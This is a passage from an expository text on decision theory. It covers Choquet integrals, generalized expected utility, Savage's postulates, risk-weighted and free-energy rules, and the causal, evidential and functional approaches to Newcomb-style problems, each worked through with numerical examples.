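In the example with three states, all the mass is on {s₁, s₂}. The lowest utility in that set is 1 for a₁ and 2 for a₂, so these are their Choquet values. For the patient, the capacities 0.2 and 0.4 become masses of 0.2 on illness 1, 0.4 on illness 2, and 0.4 on the pair. Medicine 1 is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2, and medicine 2 is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 4. The formula reduces to expected utility when all the mass is on single states, and to maximin when all of it is on the set of all states.

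Capacities that are not belief functions can have negative masses. If the patient sets ν(illness 1) = 0.8 and ν(illness 2) = 0.7, the mass on the pair is 1 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −0.5. The formula still gives the correct value for medicine 1, which is 7.2 + 2.1 − 1.5 = 7.8, but we can no longer interpret the masses as amounts of evidence. Infinite sets of states need a more general transform, which *Conditional Aggregation-Based Choquet Integral as a Choquet Integral on a Hyperspace* (2023) develops for a broader family of Choquet integrals.

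GEU cannot use this formula directly, because the Möbius transform requires subtraction, which conditions E1 to E4 do not provide. Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot (2024), in *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule*, introduce algebraic versions of the mass function and the Möbius transform, and use them to define a new form of expected utility, XEU. It extends GEU to measures that are not *decomposable*, meaning that the plausibilities of an event's separate parts do not determine the plausibility of the whole. The belief function in the three-state example is not decomposable, since s₁ and s₂ each have belief 0 but together have belief 1. XEU can represent the Choquet integral and several other rules that had no representation before. Their representation theorem shows that a rule needs to satisfy "only a very weak condition" to be representable as an XEU.

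GEU describes a₁ and a₂ by the plausibility of each single utility. These plausibilities are all 0, so this description doesn't distinguish the acts. If we record the mass on sets of utilities instead, a₁ has all its mass on {1, 2} and a₂ has all its mass on {2, 3}. These descriptions distinguish the acts and let us calculate their Choquet values. The ordinal representation also distinguishes them, but by recording every outcome in every state and copying the ranking from the rule.

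## Picking out one rule within the general formula: axioms and adjustable parameters

Generalised expected utility can reproduce almost any decision rule, so the patient cannot use it to decide until we restrict it. We can require her preferences to satisfy certain axioms and work out what conditions ⊕, ⊗ and the order on values must then meet. We can also take a family of rules that differ only in one number and choose that number.

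### Savage's postulates as constraints

Savage derived expected utility from postulates about preferences between acts. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, her ranking of acts matches their expected utilities under exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit. In *Great Expectations. Part I*, Chu and Halpern translate six of the postulates into constraints on GEU, leaving out a seventh that matters only for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

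| Postulate | Constraint on preferences | Constraint on GEU |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive | The order on the acts' values is complete and transitive |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | A preference between two acts does not depend on the states where they agree | Replacing a term that two sums share never changes how the sums compare |
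| P3 | Preferences between outcomes stay the same given any event that matters to the agent | Multiplying utilities by the plausibility of such an event preserves their order |
| P4 | Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize | The values of the two bets compare in the same way for every prize |
| P5 | She prefers some outcome to some other | One utility ranks strictly above another |
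| P6 | If she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any one part leaves the preference intact | The sums split into terms so small that replacing any one leaves their order intact |

By their Theorem 4.1, the ranking that GEU produces satisfies any selection of the postulates exactly when the decision problem satisfies the corresponding constraints. We can therefore drop a postulate and see which part of the formula changes.

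For P2, P3 and P6, the theorem covers only *additive* problems. In these, multiplying a utility by the plausibility of the union of two non-overlapping events gives the same value as multiplying it by each event's plausibility and adding the results. Problems with probabilities are additive, as are the GEU versions of maximin and maxmin expected utility, but problems with belief functions often are not. For every postulate except P1 and P5, the theorem also requires either that the agent have preferences over all the acts that can be formed from the states and outcomes, or that a substitute technical condition hold. Savage assumed such preferences throughout, even though nobody could perform many of the acts.

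Completeness is the easiest requirement to drop. Suppose the patient's credal set contains only two probability functions, which assign illness 1 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. The value of a medicine is then a pair of expected utilities, (4.2, 6.6) for medicine 1 and (8, 4) for medicine 2. If one pair ranks at least as high as another only when both of its numbers are at least as high, the patient cannot compare the medicines, but her preferences are still transitive and satisfy P2. If pairs rank by their smaller number, as in maxmin expected utility, she can compare the medicines, but her preferences no longer satisfy P2. (For an agent who keeps every postulate except completeness, Chu and Halpern name the transitivity constraint as the one to drop, which appears to be a slip.)

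Ellsberg's urn shows how P2 fails. A bet on red and a bet on black agree if the ball is yellow, because neither pays. The bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" also agree if the ball is yellow, because both pay. P2 therefore requires anyone who prefers red to black to prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Take one probability function on which the urn has no black balls and another on which it has no yellow balls:

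| | Yellow pays nothing | Yellow also pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | (1/3, 1/3), lowest 1/3 | (1, 1/3), lowest 1/3 |
| Bet on black | (0, 2/3), lowest 0 | (2/3, 2/3), lowest 2/3 |

Moving from the left column to the right adds the same term, (2/3, 0), to both bets but reverses their order. Yellow pays exactly when the bet on black would fail, so adding it removes that bet's uncertainty. Here ⊕ is ordinary addition, and the reversal comes from the order on V.

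In maximin, the failure comes from ⊕, which takes the smallest term. Suppose the patient might have a third illness, under which both medicines are worth 20. Maximin still ranks medicine 1 higher, because its smallest term is 3 and medicine 2's is 0. If both medicines are instead worth −5 under the third illness, the smallest term is −5 for each, and maximin ranks them equally despite their different values under the other two illnesses.

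Without P4, it is harder to infer an agent's beliefs from her bets. Let plausibilities and utilities run from 0 to 1, and let ⊗ be the minimum and ⊕ the maximum. These operations satisfy E1 to E4 and suit an agent with only rough grades of likelihood and value. Suppose illness 1 has plausibility 0.5, illness 2 has plausibility 1, and a losing bet has utility 0. Bets on the two illnesses both have value 0.3 if the prize has utility 0.3, but they have values 0.5 and 0.9 if the prize has utility 0.9. An observer who offered only the smaller prize would wrongly conclude that the agent considers the illnesses equally likely.

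P6 is more an assumption about how many states there are than a standard of rationality. If the two illnesses are the only states, even a patient who maximises expected utility violates it. We cannot divide illness 2 further, and reducing the value of medicine 2 under it from 10 to 0 would put medicine 2 below medicine 1. Savage needs P6 because the other five postulates do not determine a unique probability function. We could satisfy P6 by describing the states in more detail, for example by including the results of an endless series of coin tosses.

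### Weighting chances by a risk function

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps P1 and gives up P2. It adds a risk function R to the agent's credences and utilities. If the possible utilities of an act are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, its value is

x₁ + R(P(at least x₂)) · (x₂ − x₁) + … + R(P(at least xₙ)) · (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)

R rises from 0 at probability 0 to 1 at probability 1, and R(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. With R(p) = p², which gave medicine 1 a score of 3.96 and medicine 2 a score of 3.6, the patient's chances of 0.4 and 0.6 get weights of 0.16 and 0.36. These weights express how much a chance of doing better matters to her, while her beliefs about the chances stay the same. Economists such as John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari call rules of this form *rank-dependent* expected utility.

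The same risk function can produce the Allais preferences. Let winning nothing have utility 0, $1 million utility 1, and $5 million utility v. The gamble with three possible prizes is worth 0.99² + 0.10² × (v − 1), so the agent prefers $1 million for certain, which is worth 1, if v is below 2.99. In the other choice, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth 0.01v and an 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121, so the agent prefers the chance of $5 million if v is above 1.21. Both preferences hold for any v between 1.21 and 2.99.

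A draw from 100 numbered tickets illustrates the conflict with P2. Ticket 1 pays nothing under the gamble and $1 million under the alternative, while tickets 2 to 11 pay $5 million under the gamble and $1 million under the alternative. On the other 89 tickets, both options pay $1 million in one Allais choice and nothing in the other. P2 requires the agent to ignore those 89 tickets. With R(p) = p² she cannot, because they determine how much ticket 1 matters. Giving up the $1 million on ticket 1 reduces her chance of getting at least $1 million from 1 to 0.99 when the 89 tickets pay $1 million, a loss of 0.0199 in weight, and from 0.11 to 0.10 when they pay nothing, a loss of 0.0021.

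Other powers of p give other rules. With R(p) = pᵏ, medicine 1 scores 3 + 6 × 0.4ᵏ and medicine 2 scores 10 × 0.6ᵏ. Setting k = 1 gives expected utility, and as k grows the scores approach 3 and 0, the worst outcome of each medicine. The patient switches from medicine 2 to medicine 1 when k passes about 1.63.

### The free-energy family

Another family began as an account of agents with limited resources. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, consider an agent that starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x and, after deliberating, has probabilities P(x). Its *free energy* is

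expected utility under P − (1/β) × (sum over options of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)))

The sum measures how much information it takes to move from Q to P, and 1/β converts that information into units of utility. When β is positive, the agent picks the P with the highest free energy, which makes P(x) proportional to Q(x)·e^(βU(x)). For example, a patient who is initially evenly split between medicine 1, worth 5.4, and medicine 2, worth 6, takes medicine 2 with probability 0.65 if β = 1 and 0.998 if β = 10.

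Substituting the best P into the formula gives the value of the whole problem, which is the logarithm of the Q-weighted average of e^(βU), divided by β. Ortega and colleagues use the same expression for events that the agent does not control. For planning, they argue, it makes no difference who settles an outcome, only how it contributes to the agent's objective. We can therefore evaluate a medicine by replacing options with illnesses and Q with the patient's credences:

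value(a) = (1/β) log[P(s₁)·e^(βu(a, s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)·e^(βu(a, sₙ))]

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) calls free energy a "universal aggregator of value" because changing β moves it from the worst-case value, through the expected value, to the best-case value.

| β | Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards −∞ (worst case) | 3 | 0 | Medicine 1 |
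| −0.1 | 4.99 | 4.77 | Medicine 1 |
| −0.05 | 5.19 | 5.39 | Medicine 2 |
| towards 0 (expected utility) | 5.4 | 6 | Medicine 2 |
| towards +∞ (best case) | 9 | 10 | Medicine 2 |

When β is negative, the formula values each medicine as if an opponent altered the probabilities to hurt the patient but incurred a penalty for each alteration. At β = −0.1, the altered probability of illness 1 is 0.27 for medicine 1 and 0.64 for medicine 2. With these probabilities, medicine 2 has an expected utility of 3.56, and adding the opponent's penalty of 1.21 gives a total of 4.77. The total for medicine 1 is 4.61 plus 0.38, or 4.99. The altered probabilities cannot be the patient's credences, because they vary with the medicine and taking a pill does not change the diagnosis.

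Ortega and Lee prove that maximising free energy is also equivalent to playing against an imaginary adversary when β is positive, the case where the agent is choosing among its own options. This adversary can lower the value of each option but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The adversary does best by making every option equally good for the agent after the reductions. On this reading, an agent that randomises is protecting itself against the adversary's response.

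We can also write the family in GEU form. For negative β, let

p ⊗ x = x + (1/β) log p

x ⊕ y = (1/β) log(e^(βx) + e^(βy))

At β = −1, the multiplication ⊗ becomes x − log p, which Chu and Halpern use for minimax regret. In the limit as β falls towards −∞, ⊗ leaves the utility unchanged and ⊕ takes the smaller of two values, as in maximin.

For any finite negative β, these operations satisfy the constraint for P2, since adding the same term to two values never changes their order. The rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility would if we replaced every utility u with −e^(βu), so no value of β can produce the Allais preferences, whatever utilities the agent assigns to the prizes. At β = −0.1, the utilities 0, 3, 9 and 10 become −1, −0.74, −0.41 and −0.37, which shrinks the differences near the top of the scale. A patient with R(p) = p² and a patient with β = −0.1 both take medicine 1, but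 only the first violates the sure-thing principle.

The family becomes more flexible if β can vary between stages of a problem. Ortega and colleagues suggest that preferences like those in Ellsberg's cases may express distrust of a probability model. Suppose an agent thinks the urn is as likely to have no black balls as no yellow balls. She uses ordinary expectation for the draw but β = −1 for the uncertainty about the urn's contents. The bet on red is then worth 0.33 and the bet on black 0.28, while "black or yellow" is worth 0.67 and "red or yellow" 0.61, which matches the preferences Ellsberg described.

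### Setting the number

A rule with an adjustable number is easy to tune, but we learn little about the number's value from a single choice. If the patient takes medicine 1, her k may be above 1.63 or her β below about −0.073. We would need something like the Allais choices to find out which family of rules she is using.

The value of β also depends on the unit of utility. If we double every utility in the medicine example, β = −0.05 has the same effect as −0.1 had before, and the patient switches to medicine 1. But the unit is arbitrary, so doubling the utilities should not change her choice. Ortega and colleagues describe β as setting an exchange rate between information and utility, so anyone who changes the unit must adjust β to match. The risk function avoids this problem because it applies only to probabilities.

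*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux 2019) reviews similar families for agents who have no probabilities. One is Ronald Yager's *ordered weighted average*, which sorts an act's utilities from best to worst and averages them using a weight for each position. Putting all the weight on the last position gives maximin, and equal weights give the plain average. The weights determine a degree of optimism between 0 and 1, and for each degree Yager selects the most even weights that produce it. In Denœux's example, an investor compares stocks across three economic scenarios. One stock pays 22, 76 or 25, and a riskier one pays 4, 96 or 1. The steadier stock ranks first when optimism is 0.2, at 27.1 against 9.5, but the riskier one ranks first when optimism is 0.7, at 54.5 against 52.8.

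Axioms sometimes lead to a family like this without fixing its number. Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proposed four axioms for choice without probabilities:

- If some of the best acts on a long list also appear on a shorter one, they are the best acts on the shorter list.
- Renaming the acts or states changes nothing.
- If two states give the same outcome as each other under every act, deleting one of them changes nothing.
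- The rule respects dominance, so an act that is at least as good as a chosen act in every state, and better in some, is also a permissible choice.

The plain average breaks the axiom about deleting states. If the investor splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, that scenario counts for half of the average instead of a third. The stock with the highest average then changes from the one paying 22, 76 or 25 to the one paying 49, 70 or 2. Under some regularity assumptions, the four axioms imply that a choice depends only on the best and worst outcomes of each act. Denœux considers this a strong argument for the Hurwicz criterion, but the axioms do not determine how much weight the best outcome should get.

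The value of β therefore needs a justification from outside the formula. If the patient picks β after seeing which medicine the rule recommends at each value, the rule adds nothing to her own judgement about the medicines. It can guide her only if she sets β beforehand, perhaps based on choices she has made in simpler cases.

### Does a framework that represents everything explain anything?

The general formula is open to the objection that it is too flexible to have any content. The proof that every ranking has a GEU representation uses each outcome as its own utility, each event as its own plausibility and each act as its own expected utility, then copies the agent's preferences into the order on V. Chu and Halpern show that requiring additivity, or requiring ⊕ to preserve the order of values, excludes no rankings. They also prove that, for a given set of acts, states and outcomes, we can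 fix the operations, the order and the plausibility measure and still obtain every ranking by changing only the utility function.

Savage's theorem has more content than a representation theorem for generalized expected utility (GEU) because it yields a unique probability function, which gives a definite candidate for the agent's beliefs. GEU representations are not unique, even for preferences that satisfy all of Savage's postulates.

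The representation of minimax regret shows why it is risky to treat these plausibilities as beliefs, since it computes them from the utilities of the available acts. To explain a choice by beliefs and desires, we need to be able to change one without changing the other. If the patient valued a complete cure of illness 2 at 12 instead of 10, that change alone would cut the plausibility of illness 1 from about 0.37 to 0.05.

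Chu and Halpern accept that GEU offers no guidance and call this "a feature, not a bug". They want a framework for expressing and studying rules that excludes none at the start, so that they can ask which restrictions produce which properties. They also suggest that the framework could help people design rules, including for software agents that have only qualitative information about likelihoods or a user's tastes. They expect many useful rules to have short descriptions in terms of ⊕, ⊗ and the order, though they grant that some choices of these cannot be described briefly.

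This reply works for comparing and designing rules. In the common formula, maximin violates the sure-thing principle because of ⊕, while maxmin expected utility violates it because of the order, a difference that their usual definitions do not show. But the reply does not show that someone who minimises regret has the beliefs in her GEU representation. Ortega and colleagues concede a similar point about optimisation in general, which is that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it optimises, so calling a policy optimal means little until we know the objective.

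A decision rule's predictions come from the restrictions it places on the general formula. The free-energy rule with a single β rules out the Allais preferences, so observing those preferences in someone would refute it as a description of that person. GEU as a whole rules out very little. Chu and Halpern give the example of Alice, who has a red umbrella and a blue one. If the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry, carrying the red umbrella has the same outcome as carrying the blue one in every state, so GEU must rank the two acts equally. If Alice prefers the red umbrella, we can still represent her preference by including the colour in the outcomes.

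### What other general frameworks vary

*Distance.* An expected value approximates several possible values with a single number. If we measure closeness by average squared distance, the number closest to the possible utilities of medicine 1 is its expected utility, 5.4. If we measure closeness by the largest distance, the closest number is 6, halfway between 3 and 9. The same change lowers medicine 2's number from 6 to 5, so medicine 1 now ranks higher. *A Unified Framework for Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Decision Making and Inference* (*Mathematics of Operations Research*) builds a general theory on this idea. It represents uncertain quantities as operators on a Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles are defined. Each choice of a norm (a measure of size) or a divergence (a measure of difference) then gives a theory of decision and inference.

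A Hilbert norm gives the Bayesian theory. Other norms give Choquet-type rules, models from robust statistics, and the smooth model of decisions under ambiguity, with maxmin and maxmax as limiting cases. The framework also covers learning from evidence. Bayes' theorem is the only updating rule that gives the same result whether updating comes before or after calculating a prediction.

The medicine example involves a single choice, but a doctor may order a test first and prescribe after seeing the result, which may rule out some treatments. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* adapts the structures of Friedman, Chu and Halpern to such sequences of decisions. Its Plausibility-Feasibility-Utility framework adds a representation of which decisions are possible and breaks a large problem into small functions that each involve a few variables.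 A query then specifies what the agent can observe and control. The framework covers both influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs, and quantified Boolean formulas, which are logical formulas with "for all" and "there exists". General algorithms can therefore apply to problems that researchers had treated with separate methods.

*The description of acts.* In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) describe acts as simple programs, such as "if the test is positive, take medicine 1, otherwise take medicine 2", without starting from a list of states or outcomes. They prove that if an agent's preferences among programs satisfy certain axioms, we can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities for which she prefers programs with higher expected utility. If her preferences are incomplete, the construction may need several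 probability or utility functions.

Because the tests in these programs are sentences, the agent can treat two descriptions of the same fact differently. Blume and colleagues apply this to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many patients survived. For example, 34 of 100 surgical patients and 22 of 100 radiation patients were alive after five years. Others read the same data as deaths, with 66 and 78 patients dead by that time. Of the participants who read about survival, 18 per cent preferred radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about deaths.

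With states fixed in advance, "34 live" and "66 die" refer to the same event, so a model cannot distinguish choices that differ only in which description they use. Blume and colleagues construct the agent's states and include some where "34 live" is true and "66 die" is false, because she has not connected the two sentences. To model someone who has connected them, they add the equivalence to the sentences she takes for granted. Both descriptions then hold in the same states, so she must evaluate the treatments the same way under either description.

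## Causal, evidential and functional decision theory as one formula

Generalised expected utility values every act with the same plausibility measure over the states, so it does not suit problems like the drinking driver's, where the act affects the state. To handle them, we can keep ordinary probabilities and ordinary arithmetic but let the probabilities vary with the act:

V(a) = P(s₁ if a)·u(a, s₁) + … + P(sₙ if a)·u(a, sₙ)

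Here P(s if a) is the probability of state s on the supposition that the agent chooses act a. Evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend the act with the highest V(a), but they differ in how they make the supposition.

### Three ways to suppose an act

In evidential theory, the agent supposes that she *learns* she is choosing a, so P(s if a) is P(s and a)/P(a). The supposition can change the probability of anything correlated with the act, including past events.

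In causal theory, she supposes that she *brings a about*. A common way to make this precise uses Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. We cut the arrows that lead into the act, set the act to a, and recompute the probabilities of its direct and indirect effects. Everything else keeps its present probability.

In functional theory, she supposes that her *decision function*, the mathematical function from beliefs and goals to acts that her reasoning computes, has the output a. Other systems may compute the same function or contain a model of it, so they would differ too if its output were different. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) compares this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If we suppose that this sum had a different answer, we must suppose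 that both displays would differ. The paper calls this connection *subjunctive dependence*. The calculators' colours are not connected in this way. If both happen to be pink, supposing that one is green gives us no reason to suppose that the other is green too.

Functional decision theory is the newest of the three and grew out of Wei Dai's "updateless" and Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theories. Levinstein and Soares presented it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). According to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, many people in the online rationality community take it very seriously, but academic decision theorists do not.

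Yudkowsky and Soares show that the three theories agree whenever the act causes all the correlations between it and the rest of the world, as in the driver's case.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of disagreement in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing, and left it empty if she predicted two-boxing. Each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

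| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

For evidential theory, one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full:

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

In causal decision theory, the agent's act cannot change what the predictor has already done. If p is her credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by 1,000, whatever p is and however accurate the predictor is.

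Functional theory gives the same figures as evidential theory, 990,000 and 11,000, but for a different reason. The predictor works from an accurate model of how the agent reasons. If the agent's decision function had a different output, the model's output would very probably have been different too, and so would the prediction.

The evidential figures depend on what the agent believes about herself. If she is certain that she will two-box, P(one-boxing) is 0 and the probability conditional on one-boxing is undefined. Ellery Eells argued that self-knowledge can also remove the correlation between her choice and the prediction. Suppose her beliefs and desires cause both, and she knows them by introspection. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so the box is equally likely to be full whichever act she supposes, and evidential theory also recommends two-boxing.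 This argument, known as the *tickle defence*, requires that she know her beliefs and desires and act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can fail if the predictor knows more about her decision-making than she does.

Supporters of one-boxing point out that one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, because every one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can accept that it is rational to pay in advance to become a one-boxer and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes have been filled. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor doesn't reward a particular way of reasoning, since anyone who predictably one-boxes gets the million. They consider such problems fair and judge a theory by how much utility agents who follow it get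 in them. But they have no formal definition of fairness, so their claim that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem is a conjecture.

### Separating functional from evidential theory

Evidential and functional theory give different advice when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent that trades shares. There is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is always honest has read the agent's source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. She finds out whether there is a scandal, and she sends the agent a message demanding $100 million in exactly two cases:

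- There is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay.
- There is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse.

The message explains this arrangement but leaves out which case applies. Once the agent has received it, paying is conclusive evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is conclusive evidence that there is one. Evidential theory therefore recommends paying, because the expected loss is $100 million if the agent pays and $150 million if it refuses. Even perfect knowledge of its own beliefs and desires doesn't help the agent, because the message still links its act to the scandal.

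Functional theory compares the two possible outputs of the agent's decision function on receiving the message. The scandal does not depend on that output, but the researcher's prediction does, and so does whether she sends the message. Losses are in millions of dollars:

| Output on receiving the message | No scandal (0.996) | Scandal (0.004) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | message arrives, loses 100 | no message, loses 150 | 100.2 |
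| Refuse | no message, loses 0 | message arrives, loses 150 | 0.6 |

The agent should refuse. Causal theory also recommends refusing, because paying costs $100 million and has no effect on whether there is a scandal.

The functional calculation includes cases in which no message arrives, even though the agent has already received one. Under causal and evidential theory, the agent first updates the probabilities on the message and then compares acts. Under functional theory, the agent instead uses the message to identify which output of the function it is choosing, and evaluates that output across every case that could have arisen. Functional theory therefore differs from the other two both in how it handles evidence and in how it supposes an act.

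The second difference appears when both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The predictor now fills the second box only if she predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees the million. Causal and evidential theory both recommend taking both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. In the functional calculation, an agent who one-boxes on seeing a full box gets the million 99 per cent of the time and otherwise takes $1,000 from the pair with the empty box, for an expected $990,010. An agent who two-boxes on seeing a full box sees one only 1 per cent of the time, and expects $11,000. Functional theory therefore recommends leaving the $1,000, even though the agent can see that taking it would not lose her the million.

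*On Functional Decision Theory* objects that taking both boxes is the rational choice here, since it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who do so usually end up poorer. The two sides agree about what the agent would receive in each case but disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results in the situation she is in, or by the results of being disposed to choose that way across all the situations the predictor might have put her in.

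### Joyce's theory of supposition

In the chapter *A General Theory of Conditional Beliefs* of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce concludes that evidential and causal decision theory share the same underlying theory of value. On both theories, "all value is news value", meaning that the value of an act is how much the agent would welcome the news of having performed it. The theories differ in how the agent should suppose that the news is true.

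Evidential theorists use *indicative* supposition, in which the agent provisionally accepts a proposition while keeping its evidential connections to her other beliefs. She never has to give up anything she is certain of. Causal theorists use *subjunctive* supposition, in which she considers what would happen if she performed the act. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill. Learning that she took the $1 suggests she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she *were* to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would be poorer.

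Both kinds of supposition can start from the same probabilities. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's original problem thinks she is equally likely to one-box or two-box. There are four possible worlds:

| World | Before supposing | Learning that she one-boxes | Bringing about one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxes, full | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-boxes, empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxes, full | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
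| Two-boxes, empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To condition on one-boxing, we delete the worlds where she two-boxes and scale up the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. For the causal version, Joyce uses *imaging*, which moves each deleted world's probability to the nearest worlds where she one-boxes. Those worlds have the same amount in the opaque box as the deleted one, so the chance that the box is full stays at 0.5. One-boxing is then worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000.

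Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, proves a theorem that covers both operations. Savage's theorem starts from preferences among acts, whereas Joyce's starts from an agent's comparative judgements about which propositions are more probable under a given supposition and which she prefers under it. If these judgements satisfy certain axioms, a system of probabilities and utilities represents them, unique except for the zero and unit of utility, and she prefers whatever has the higher expected utility under the supposition. The result is evidential theory if the supposition is indicative and causal theory if it is subjunctive.

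The theorem removes an argument for evidential theory, namely that it already had a representation theorem, by Ethan Bolker, while causal theory had none that Joyce considered adequate. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either kind of supposition. It also needs judgements about probability as a separate input, so we cannot use it to recover an agent's beliefs from her preferences alone.

The theorem also leaves open exactly what subjunctive supposition is, and causal theorists have several versions. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* orders them by how much they assume about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper assume that there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, for $100. If there is no fact about how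 the coin would land, "you would lose $99" and "you would lose $100" both have probability 0. The bet then has expected utility 0, so their theory wrongly permits taking it. David Lewis assumes only that there is a fact about what the *chances* of each outcome would be, and imaging does not require even that. Gallow proves that the versions agree when their stronger assumptions hold.

The causal formula can also give unstable advice when no act is best in every state. In a case from *Tournament Decision Theory*, Death has predicted whether the agent will be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow and will wait for her there. She would rather die in Aleppo, where her family lives:

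| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 |

If Death is almost never wrong, evidential theory assigns a value of about 100 to staying and about 0 to leaving. Causal theory recommends staying only if her credence that Death is in Aleppo is at most 0.55. But that credence depends on where she expects to go, so causal theory recommends leaving when she is confident that she will stay, and staying when she is confident that she will leave. In Joyce's later version, she can adjust her credences until neither option looks better, and she ends up 55 per cent confident that she will stay.

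Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Joyce's theorem also covers functional decision theory, because the theorem does not specify the kind of supposition. It does cover the theory, but only if the agent has coherent probabilities on the supposition that her decision function gives a different output from its actual one.

### Kosoy's model of policies

Vanessa Kosoy's formal model takes those probabilities as given and examines when the theories agree. Its basic objects are *policies*. A policy specifies what the agent would do in each situation that might arise within the problem, such as "pay if the message arrives". The model has four parts:

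- a set Ω of complete outcomes, each describing everything relevant that happens
- a loss L for each outcome, which the agent wants to keep low
- for each policy π, the event C(π) that the agent's behaviour is *consistent* with π
- for each policy π, a probability distribution ν(π) over the outcomes in C(π)

Functional decision theory selects the policy with the lowest expected loss under its own distribution. An outcome can be consistent with several policies. For instance, if no message arrives, the agent's behavior is consistent both with a policy of paying on request and with one of refusing.

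A problem is *formally causal* if any two policies π and π′ give the same probability to every event contained in both C(π) and C(π′). Intuitively, a difference between policies should affect only what happens after the agent acts on it. Suppose a doctor runs a test and considers two policies that differ only in what to prescribe if the result is positive. The problem is formally causal only if both policies give the same probability to a negative result and everything that follows from it. The blackmail problem fails this condition because "scandal, no message" is consistent with both policies, but its probability is 0.004 if the agent would pay and 0 if it would refuse.

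Newcomb's original problem satisfies the condition because no outcome is consistent with both one-boxing and two-boxing, so the two distributions cannot conflict. "Formally causal" is therefore a weaker condition than its name suggests. Kosoy states that evidential and functional theory agree in every formally causal problem where the agent's choices form a decision tree, which explains why both recommend one-boxing.

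Causal theory still recommends two-boxing because its distributions depend on both the policy the agent *actually* has, which the predictor has examined, and the policy she is *considering*, which controls her act. Changing the policy she is considering while keeping her actual policy fixed leaves the contents of the box unchanged. Causal and functional theory agree in a formally causal problem if the actual policy makes no difference to these distributions. In Newcomb's problem, the actual policy affects the contents of the box, so the causal calculation also needs the agent's credences about which policy she has.

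Kosoy's preferred alternative, *disambiguative decision theory*, uses a single set of distributions, much like a credal set, instead of a separate distribution for each policy. To evaluate a policy, the agent calculates the expected loss under each distribution, counting only outcomes consistent with the policy, and takes the largest result. She then chooses the policy for which this number is smallest.

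In the blackmail problem, let the set contain the distribution for a payer and the distribution for a refuser. The policy of paying scores 100.2 under the first and 0 under the second, so its value is 100.2. Refusing scores 0.6 under both. The agent therefore refuses, without having to know which distribution belongs to which policy.

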